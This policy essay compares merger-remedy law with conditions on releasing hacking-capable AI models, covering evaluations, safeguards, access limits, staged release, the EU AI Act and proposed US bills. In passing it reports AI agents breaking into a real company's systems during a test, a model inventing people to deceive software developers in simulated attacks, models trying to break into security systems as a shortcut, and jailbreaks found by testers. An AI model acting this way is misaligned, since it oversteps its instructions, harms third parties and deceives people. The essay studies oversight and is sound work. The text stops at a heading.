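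Judge P. Casey Pitts found two violations of the Tunney Act. The companies had not disclosed some of their contacts, including meetings with officials from the CIA and the Defense Department. The Justice Department had told the public that its only alternative was a trial, although it had considered several other remedies. He still approved the settlement on August 12, 2026.

Pitts approved the settlement because rejecting it might have left no remedy at all. He wrote that blocking the merger would clearly protect competition better, but he had no power to order that in this review. If he rejected the settlement, the department might lose at trial, partly because the merged company would have only about 27% of the market, or it might drop the case, which it could do without his permission. The same reasoning would support almost any settlement by a department that was unwilling to go to trial,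 because a weak remedy looks better when the department is less willing to litigate.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the court had approved the settlement under duress after the administration threatened to drop the lawsuit. The order describes dismissal as a reasonable possibility but records no such threat. Legal experts now question whether the Tunney Act still has any practical effect, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). Review under the Act did expose the lobbying, but only because the states took part. The states can still sue to challenge the merger themselves.

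### Conditions unrelated to the harm

During the talks, HPE also offered an "Invest in America" plan to invest more than $70 billion in the United States over five years, expand a factory in Wisconsin and give $50 million to university engineering programs. None of this would have given customers another supplier of wireless networks. Slater objected to including the plan, according to Alford, and the department left it out of the final settlement. Pitts called it irrelevant to his decision, and HPE says there is no side deal.

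Such an offer can suit both sides, because the company gives up little by promising investments it had already planned, and politicians can announce new jobs. Customers who pay more because of the merger get nothing in return.

In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its competitor Interpublic (IPG) under an order that bars Omnicom from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Critics saw this as a political demand. The FTC replied that the order addressed the harm it had alleged, which was that the merger would make it easier for advertising companies to coordinate. It also noted that individual clients could still choose where to advertise. The condition was therefore more closely related to the alleged harm than HPE's investment plan was, but it covered only one subject on which the companies might coordinate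 and did nothing to replace the competitor that Omnicom was buying.

Farrell considers whether unrelated conditions are wrong in principle. If a merger saves $100 million and costs consumers $30 million, the companies could compensate consumers in some other way and leave everyone better off. This might also be cheaper than selling a business. But Farrell suspects the compensation would go to people who could obstruct the deal, while future customers got nothing. Officials would also struggle to work out how much of an unrelated benefit would make up for the harm. And if companies expect to hand over part of the gains from every merger, including harmless ones, they have less reason to look for efficient mergers.

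Agency independence offers less protection against political conditions than it used to. A Supreme Court decision made the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

A government that could hold back a valuable AI model would have the same temptation. The developer might agree to change how the model answers political questions, or to build a data center in a particular state, even though neither would make the model safer. A law could require officials to name the danger each condition is meant to reduce and to publish the other terms they considered. But the Justice Department already had a duty to describe its alternatives in the HPE case, so the law would also have to let someone outside the negotiations demand the documents.

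## What conditions on an AI release could require

Conditions on releasing an AI model could take three main forms. A government could require safeguards that make the model harder to misuse. It could restrict access by limiting who may use the model, switching off some of its functions or forbidding the developer to publish its weights. Or it could require staged deployment, in which the developer opens the model to successively wider groups and each step depends on the results of the last. Developers have already tried all three, mostly voluntarily.

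Most of the examples below concern hacking, the danger that led companies and the US government to hold back several models in 2026. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, and both may make the same request.

### Evidence of harm: the Zero Energy test

A merger authority works out what harm it expects before it asks for a remedy. For hacking, some of the best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had rated both "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it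 can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In its earlier test networks, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The medians below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

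| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No model had finished the AI Security Institute's previous test, a small and weakly defended network, until April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in three of ten attempts, according to the institute.

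Zero Energy was probably easier than a real target in two ways. It had automated defenses but no security team watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models still had no passwords. Other differences could have made it harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', which left fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists these limits and notes that the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

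The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the harm to expect if OpenAI released the models without safeguards, not what a member of the public could do with the safeguards on. The equivalent in a merger review is estimating what would happen to prices in the 40 towns if the chains sold no stores. A government would need a second test, with the safeguards on, to find out whether the remedy worked.

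The finding would also have to come in time. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released it on November 17. The public saw the result on December 1, two weeks after the release.

### Required safeguards

A release condition could require safeguards against misuse by people with ordinary access to a hosted model. This would resemble a conduct remedy, because the developer would have to show before release that the safeguards work and then keep them working for as long as the model is available.

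When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which still answered the user but was less able to do harm. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that releasing a model with Mythos's hacking abilities to everyone would take highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. The difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Precision matters less when doubtful requests go to a weaker model, because a user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This may be why Anthropic felt able to go ahead with the release.

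The company did not say in that post what score would count as "highly robust". The lack of an agreed standard mattered a few days later, in the dispute over the software flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify. A condition with a pass mark would have given Anthropic and the government a way to decide how serious the discovery was, though it would not have prevented it.

OpenAI published more figures when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test measured only the refusals OpenAI had trained into the model and left out its other safeguards. One set of classifiers tracks the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. A further pair of monitors first picks out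 conversations about hacking or biology and then blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep making harmful requests.

A success rate of 91.5% can still be too low against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. If a separate filter caught 95% of the requests that get past the model, the chance per attempt would fall to 0.085 × 0.05, or about 0.4%, and the chance over 20 attempts to about 8%. The 95% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. A single trick that defeats both would remove the filter's benefit. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately to make this less likely.

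A condition should state how many attacks the safeguards must withstand, as well as how often they must stop a single attack. OpenAI already uses a similar measure in one of its tests, which a model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a fixed number of attacks.

Safeguards work least well on requests that are dangerous or useful depending on who makes them. A security engineer often needs a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to show that the flaw is serious enough to repair, and an attacker needs the same code. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% for vetted users of a program called Daybreak Blue. The model's ability was the same in both cases. A filter based only on the request can't reliably separate engineers from attackers, so developers combine safeguards with rules about who gets access.

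Stronger safeguards also block more harmless work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra on biology requests. The model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. A government need not limit how many harmless requests a model refuses, because the developer loses customers when it refuses them, but it should expect the developer to press for looser safeguards.

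#### When the model causes the harm

A model can also do harm that its user never asked for. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and for GPT-6 Astra it added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop it mid-task. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may do damage before a monitor stops it, and that the monitors don't cover every way of connecting to the model.

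Tests of this danger have given conflicting results. OpenAI gave its models hacking problems that were extremely hard or impossible, with the option of breaking into nearby security systems as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its instructions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one kind of attack, it invented people to deceive software developers. The institute's test was entirely simulated, and the classifiers meant to stop such behavior were off.

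Both results can be true, because the tests gave the models different incentives to go beyond their instructions. A condition such as "the model must stay within its instructions" is therefore too vague for a government to enforce. The developer could meet it on one test and fail it on another, so the condition has to name the test, or at least who chooses it.

#### A repair before release

The merger record favors remedies that companies carry out before closing, and AI developers can sometimes fix problems before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. With the outer filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused SecureBio's requests about getting around the checks that DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. SecureBio delivered its final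 report on November 13, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

The full set of safeguards had blocked these requests, so the public might never have noticed the weakness. But the repair restored a second layer of protection, and the work took less than three weeks from first access to final report. If OpenAI had instead promised to repair the weakness after release, it would have relied on the outer filters until the repair was done.

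### Access restrictions

An access restriction keeps a dangerous ability away from people who might misuse it, even if no safeguard can tell their requests from legitimate ones. It has to apply from the first day onward.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of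 which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Vetting users resembles approving the buyer of divested stores, because in both cases the authority judges a third party on whom the remedy depends. Officials vetting an organization that wants to use a hacking model would ask whether the organization has systems to defend and can protect its account from thieves.

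Approving one buyer is much easier than approving every user. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations will need advanced hacking tools to defend themselves. If a government or company vetted 200,000 of them and wrongly admitted one in 1,000, it would let in 200 that it should have rejected. Honest users can also have their passwords stolen, so OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security. It also continues to monitor vetted users. Even with Daybreak Blue access, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of hacking requests that OpenAI had not designed the program to cover. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, which could happen while it works for a trustworthy customer.

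The government can also choose who gets access. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the strongest version, Sol, to roughly 20 partners that the government had approved individually, The Next Web (2026) reported. OpenAI agreed but objected to this becoming "the long-term default", in a statement quoted by DW. Individual approval lets officials block questionable customers, but it also lets them favor friendly ones, and a company left off the list may fall behind its competitors. Published criteria, like those for buyers in merger cases, would make favoritism easier to detect.

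A developer can switch off part of what the model does instead of excluding people. OpenAI blocks anyone outside its trusted program from running large-scale searches for software flaws or attacks that combine several exploits. This is the nearest AI equivalent to selling stores in only 40 of 500 towns, because it removes the harmful part of the product and leaves the rest. But disabling a function on a hosted model is another conduct remedy, because the developer still has the function and can turn it back on in a moment, whereas the chains no longer own the stores they sold.

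#### Withholding the weights

Of these conditions, a ban on publishing the weights comes closest to a structural remedy, because it determines who holds an asset. Officials would not need to evaluate a filter to check whether the public can download the model. The other conditions also depend on the ban, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and ignore the list of approved users.

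The comparison fails on incentives. A store sale brings in a new grocer that profits from competing, but a ban on releasing a model's weights brings in no new competitor. The developer keeps the same motives, including the wish to sell as much access as it can. The ban may even reduce competition, since other companies cannot build on the model.

A ban on publishing a model's weights would legally be a conduct remedy. A sale is complete on a particular day, but the developer would have to keep withholding the weights and protecting them from theft for as long as the condition lasts. Publishing them even once would permanently end the protection.

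A condition closer to a divestiture would give an independent organization the right to decide who may use the dangerous functions, much as Microsoft sold its cloud streaming rights to Ubisoft. Ubisoft's profit motive suited its task, but an organization paid for each approval might approve too many users, so a fixed fee might be better.

A ban also protects the public only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. The UK institute found that models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. These figures come from tests without active defenders, so they may not apply to real attacks. If they are roughly right, withholding one company's weights protects the public for less than a year.

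### Staged deployment

Officials and developers can't predict every danger before a release. Staged deployment limits the damage from a mistake by letting a small group use the model first. The developer has to pass a new test before each expansion of access, and it can stop if something goes wrong.

OpenAI voluntarily used a form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that wrote fairly convincing text. In February it announced the model but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

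Each stage of GPT-2's release made a larger version of the model public, whereas the stages of 2026 expanded the group of users. Anyone could download each version of GPT-2, so OpenAI could delay the next one but could not recall those already released. It also lost control of the pace in August, when two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-size model. The fears about GPT-2 now seem exaggerated, but OpenAI could not have known that in February. The nine-month release gave the company and outside researchers time to study how people used the smaller versions and how well software could detect machine-written text.

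OpenAI staged access to particular abilities of GPT-6 Astra. It first delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then released the model widely with advanced hacking help switched off, gave a small group of testers access to that help, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue.

The closest merger remedy is the upfront buyer in its European form, where the companies have clearance but may not merge until the authority has approved a buyer. In both cases, permission for the next step depends on an event that the authority can check. But a merger usually has only one such step, so the two chains can't merge in 50 towns, see what happens to prices and then ask to merge in the rest.

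Releasing a model to a small group first may give misleadingly good results. The partners in Project Glasswing wanted to protect their own software, so their experience showed much more about how well Mythos Preview could find flaws than about what criminals would try. A staged release works best for dangers that careful users run into by accident, such as a model deleting files. For deliberate misuse, the early group has to include people whose job is to attack the safeguards.

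Even then, the results depend on what the attackers can see. Four private firms attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, which the company then acted to counter. The two groups may not have counted the same things as jailbreaks, but the difference in their results is a reason to give official testers as much access as the company's staff have.

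Staging can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic's early users could repair flaws before similar models became common. By June, however, the main delay had shifted from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and writing repairs. A stage that lasted until partners had found 10,000 flaws would therefore achieve little if most were still unrepaired when it ended.

### Who decided on the restrictions

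| Release | Restriction | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger versions came out later | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organizations only | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9 | Some requests went to a weaker model | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | No access for foreign nationals without a license | US Commerce Department, by order |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | About 20 approved partners at first | OpenAI, because the White House asked |
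| GPT-6 Astra, September | Delay, then hacking help for vetted users only | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Hacking help for vetted users only | OpenAI |

Anthropic said in April that it was discussing Mythos Preview with US officials, but it did not say that the officials had asked for the restriction. OpenAI attributed the delay of GPT-6 Astra to its own framework and mentioned no government request. The government's role in the limits on GPT-5.6 is disputed. OpenAI said that customers initially needed government clearance to use the model, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported. When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied giving a "green light", saying OpenAI did not need one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

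The companies' voluntary restrictions show that such conditions are technically possible, since developers have worked under them despite strong reasons to sell widely. But developers might not accept stricter ones. A company that chooses its own restrictions can pick those that burden it least and relax them when a competitor releases a similar model.

### An invented set of conditions

Suppose a developer has a hosted model called Heron, which is very good at hacking, and a law lets the government hold back its release. After a month of talks, the two sides agree on the following terms, in which all numbers and dates are illustrative.

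**Finding of harm.** With its safeguards off, Heron broke into a hardened test network without human help in nine of ten runs, at a median cost of $200. Unrestricted release would let people with little skill attack hospitals, water companies and other organizations with weak defenses. The government has found no other harm, and every condition it requests relates to this one.

**Safeguards.** Before the public release, outside testers give Heron 300 new attack tasks with its safeguards on, and it must complete none of them. Ten skilled testers then spend 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and must not find one. If anyone finds one after release, the developer has 48 hours to block it. If the developer misses that deadline, it must switch off the functions that the jailbreak unlocks.

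**Access.** The developer does not give the weights to anyone. It opens the model to three groups in turn.

| Group | What Heron will do for them | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| 60 organizations that maintain critical software | Find flaws, write exploits and attack the organization's own networks | March 1, 2027 |
| Security professionals who have proved their identity | Find and repair flaws, and write exploits that run only on an isolated copy of the software | May 1, 2027 |
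| The public | Everything except hacking, with requests about it going to a weaker model | July 1, 2027 |

**Tests for widening access.** Before May 1, testers pretend to be thieves who have stolen the passwords of 20 partner accounts. The developer must detect and lock at least 19 of those accounts within an hour. Before July 1, Heron must pass the safeguard tests, and the partners must repair 70% of the critical flaws they reported by April 1. Once the developer submits its results, officials have 15 working days to object in writing. If they don't, the next group gets access.

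The conditions expire on December 31, 2027, or earlier if a model with downloadable weights breaks into the same network as often as Heron at a similar cost. To extend them, the government has to make a new finding of harm.

The finding concerns hacking, so officials could not use these terms to demand concessions on anything else. The public gets the rest of the model in July because nothing in the finding counts against using Heron to write letters or plan a budget.

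The test uses 300 tasks because, if Heron's safeguards failed once in every 100 tasks, the chance of getting through 300 independent tasks without a failure would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A model that passes therefore probably fails less than 1% of the time on tasks of this kind. But at a 1% failure rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1,000-hour search covers some of that risk, because it tests what persistent attackers can do.

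Suppose Heron completes two of the 300 tasks in June. The developer retrains a filter and asks for another test. The testers have to write new tasks, since the developer could otherwise block only the two tasks Heron completed. The government also has to limit the number of retests. If the true failure rate were 1%, a developer that took the test ten times without improving anything would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The government could require a documented change to the safeguards before each retest and add 100 tasks each time.

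If Heron passes on July 20, the public release slips by about three weeks, or up to six if officials use all 15 working days. The developer loses money every day of the delay, so it has a good reason to prepare early. Officials need a deadline because without one they could delay the release indefinitely by never replying, and use the delay to obtain something unrelated to hacking.

The repair target is the weakest of these terms because it depends on the partners. They may be slow for reasons the developer can't control, and a partner that competes with the developer might delay on purpose. Merger remedies have a similar weakness when they depend on the buyer's success. The government could relax the target by counting a flaw as repaired once the developer has supplied a working fix, even if the partner has not installed it.

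The end date depends on how quickly other models catch up. If models with downloadable weights stay four to seven months behind, one of them would match Heron between July and October 2027, assuming that Heron was the most capable model when its first users got it on March 1. The conditions might therefore end before December 31, perhaps only weeks after the public release. Officials would still have to check that the newer model was as cheap and reliable as Heron, because criminals' access to a slightly worse tool would not justify giving them a better one. On these assumptions, the conditions would give defenders four to seven months to repair their systems before attackers could download a model as good as Heron.

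## Laws and agreements that could make AI release conditions binding

The terms for Heron assumed a law that let the government hold back the model and enforce whatever the two sides agreed. No such law exists in the United States. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission turn a developer's promises into binding commitments, but developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Two American states have used their power over nonprofits to obtain promises from OpenAI about model releases. Members of Congress have proposed broader powers, and Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill.

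### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The strictest duties cover models that may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents or loss of human control.

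The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may request from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters including documentation and copyright. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which is the most drastic request, but the article sets no separate test for it.

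This list leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. An official who thought a model's hacking filter was too weak would therefore probably have to evaluate the model before demanding a better filter. The Commission can require extensive access for an evaluation, including to the model's weights.

Suppose Heron is already on sale in Europe, and an evaluation shows that its filter lets through one dangerous request in 20. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The developer might offer to rebuild the filter within 30 days and send all hacking requests to a weaker model until then. The Commission could then make this offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. But the AI Office can skip the dialogue, the developer can offer nothing, and the Commission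 can reject the offer and request its own measures.

Commitments under Article 93 of the EU AI Act have to address a systemic risk in the EU, which gives developers some protection against unrelated demands. A promise to build a data center in France, for example, would not qualify. But Article 93 sets no deadline for the talks between the Commission and the developer. It also does not require the Commission to ask outsiders whether the commitments would work, although the Commission usually does so in merger cases.

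*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to one used in EU antitrust cases, in which a company offers behavioral remedies to end an investigation without a finding that it broke the law. Merging companies, by contrast, make their offers while the law bars them from closing the deal. A company under antitrust investigation can usually continue the disputed conduct while it negotiates, and so can an AI developer whose model is already on the market. Researchers working for the Commission found that such antitrust remedies have often fallen short.

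#### Stopping a release in an emergency

The European Commission can order interim measures that keep a particular model off the market under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July. To do so, it must find that the developer appears to have broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety.

This power is much narrower than the waiting period for mergers. Before the launch, officials would have to learn of the danger and find an apparent violation. If a model was dangerous but its developer seemed to have followed every rule, they could not use the power. A developer might also challenge the power itself, because the Commission created it in rules based on articles of the Act on evaluations and the procedure for fines.

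#### Fines and enforcement so far

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a law firm's note, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A company of the same size that broke a merger commitment could face a fine of up to €2 billion.

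If a developer breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can also reopen proceedings it had closed. Unlike merger decisions, Article 93 does not divide commitments into conditions and obligations. A breach does not automatically cancel the developer's right to sell the model, because that right did not depend on the commitments.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic and noted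 that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached.

The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter urging EU leaders to follow them with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. As of the November 24 newsletter, there was no public sign that the Commission had made any developer's commitments binding under Article 93, so the procedure is untested. Christoph warned in May that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, developers would conclude that the AI Office did not want a confrontation.

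### The conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained promises about OpenAI's releases because a nonprofit controls the company. They have no general power to approve AI models. OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

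OpenAI was in a similar position to two companies waiting to merge, because it had a valuable transaction to complete and an objection from either state could have led to a court fight. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that part after the two attorneys general intervened, and Delaware then spent months reviewing the new plan. In October 2025, just over a year after Delaware's review began, both states agreed not to object.

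#### The safety committee

The main promises concern OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, a contract will also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the state that contract and any material amendments to it.

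The committee's chair, who was Zico Kolter when the deal closed, must sit on the nonprofit's board. The chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

These terms establish who can stop a release, but not when they must. Suppose Heron belonged to OpenAI and failed two of its 300 safeguard tests. The attorneys general would have no vote. The committee could halt or approve the release, and neither choice would in itself break the agreement.

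The committee may also be less independent than its powers suggest. Within a year of the reorganization, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board. The others may serve on both boards, so most of the people overseeing the committee could also be directors of the business it is supposed to restrain. California requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties to each board, but training is a weak substitute for appointing different people to each.

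#### Notice and enforcement

The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in control of the company, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the nonprofit's rights over the company. The state can hire experts to review the plan at the nonprofit's expense. Material changes to the safety committee's authority require only "advance notice", with no minimum number of days. Delaware must also receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice gives the states time to go to court but does not give them the power to veto a change.

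The 21-day rule also applies if OpenAI wants to move either headquarters out of California, which has nothing to do with the safety of its models. The headquarters promise comes first in California's list, whereas Hewlett Packard Enterprise's final settlement did not include its investment plan.

The California memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court will resolve any disputes under it. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to ask the court for a suitable remedy. Both attorneys general have said they are willing to act. California's Rob Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who followed the restructuring.

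The California memorandum took effect when both sides signed it, without the public comment period or the judge's finding of public interest that the Tunney Act requires. Its terms are public, though, unlike those of the commitments Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June 2026.

Other states could not easily copy this approach because it depended on a nonprofit controlling the developer and on a single transaction that OpenAI wanted to complete. An ordinary company such as Google has no charitable mission for an attorney general to protect, and OpenAI does not need the states' consent each time it releases a model.

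### Proposals in Congress

Three bills with sponsors in Congress would give the federal government more direct power over releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the bill that Anthropic circulated privately.

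| Proposal | How the government could stop a release | Who would do the testing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act | No advanced model could come out without approval | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model | Government evaluators inside the companies |
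| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court | Evaluators registered with the department |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, would have required large developers to follow published safety frameworks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the frameworks would have had to meet minimum requirements and cover topics such as catastrophic risks, the security of model weights and deployment decisions.

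According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article in favor of the bill, the Commerce Department would have stepped in only if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's July text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but sets no threshold for how soon or how likely the catastrophe must be. In the Heron case, the developer could argue that no attack was impending, while officials could reply that criminals would start using the model the day it was released.

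Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, had not formally joined it by early December. A regulator without standards can still block a model, but it has no agreed basis for deciding what the developer must do to get the model released.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. This proposal is the closest to European merger control because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They would have to wait for an answer, so the government would not need to discover a danger and rush to stop the launch.

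Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. The bill would do more than that, since the administration has so far relied on requests and an export order of doubtful legality. A statute could give the regulator clear authority and limit that authority, for example with a deadline for decisions.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Maloy is a Republican, and in early December this was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. Jacobs describes its civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

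Under the later discussion draft, government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

One provision resembles a negotiated commitment. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a company to "specify" limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and then to "adhere" to those limits. The developer would write the terms, at least at first, and be legally bound by them. Their strictness would depend on whether officials could reject limits that were too loose.

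The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the draft would apply only after 18 months. That is a long time when models with downloadable weights catch up with closed ones in months. Until the standards were in place, if a developer and the Commerce Secretary disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, there would be no official test to settle it.

#### How conditions might arise under these bills

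Hashim and colleagues describe no formal procedure for negotiating conditions in any of the three bills. Negotiations would probably take place anyway, because an official with the power to block a model can tell the developer what would make it acceptable, and a developer that refused could lose the release. But such an informal deal could be as hard to examine as the one Anthropic reached in June.

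Congress could avoid this by adding a procedure like the one in Article 93, with a duty to publish the terms. It would also have to specify the consequences for a developer that broke the terms, as the European merger rules do.

A developer could normally challenge a blocking order in federal court. Under general administrative law, judges ask whether the agency acted lawfully and had good reasons, and they don't usually remake its decision. The developer would therefore start at a disadvantage, and its model would lose value before the court ruled.

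#### Anthropic's draft

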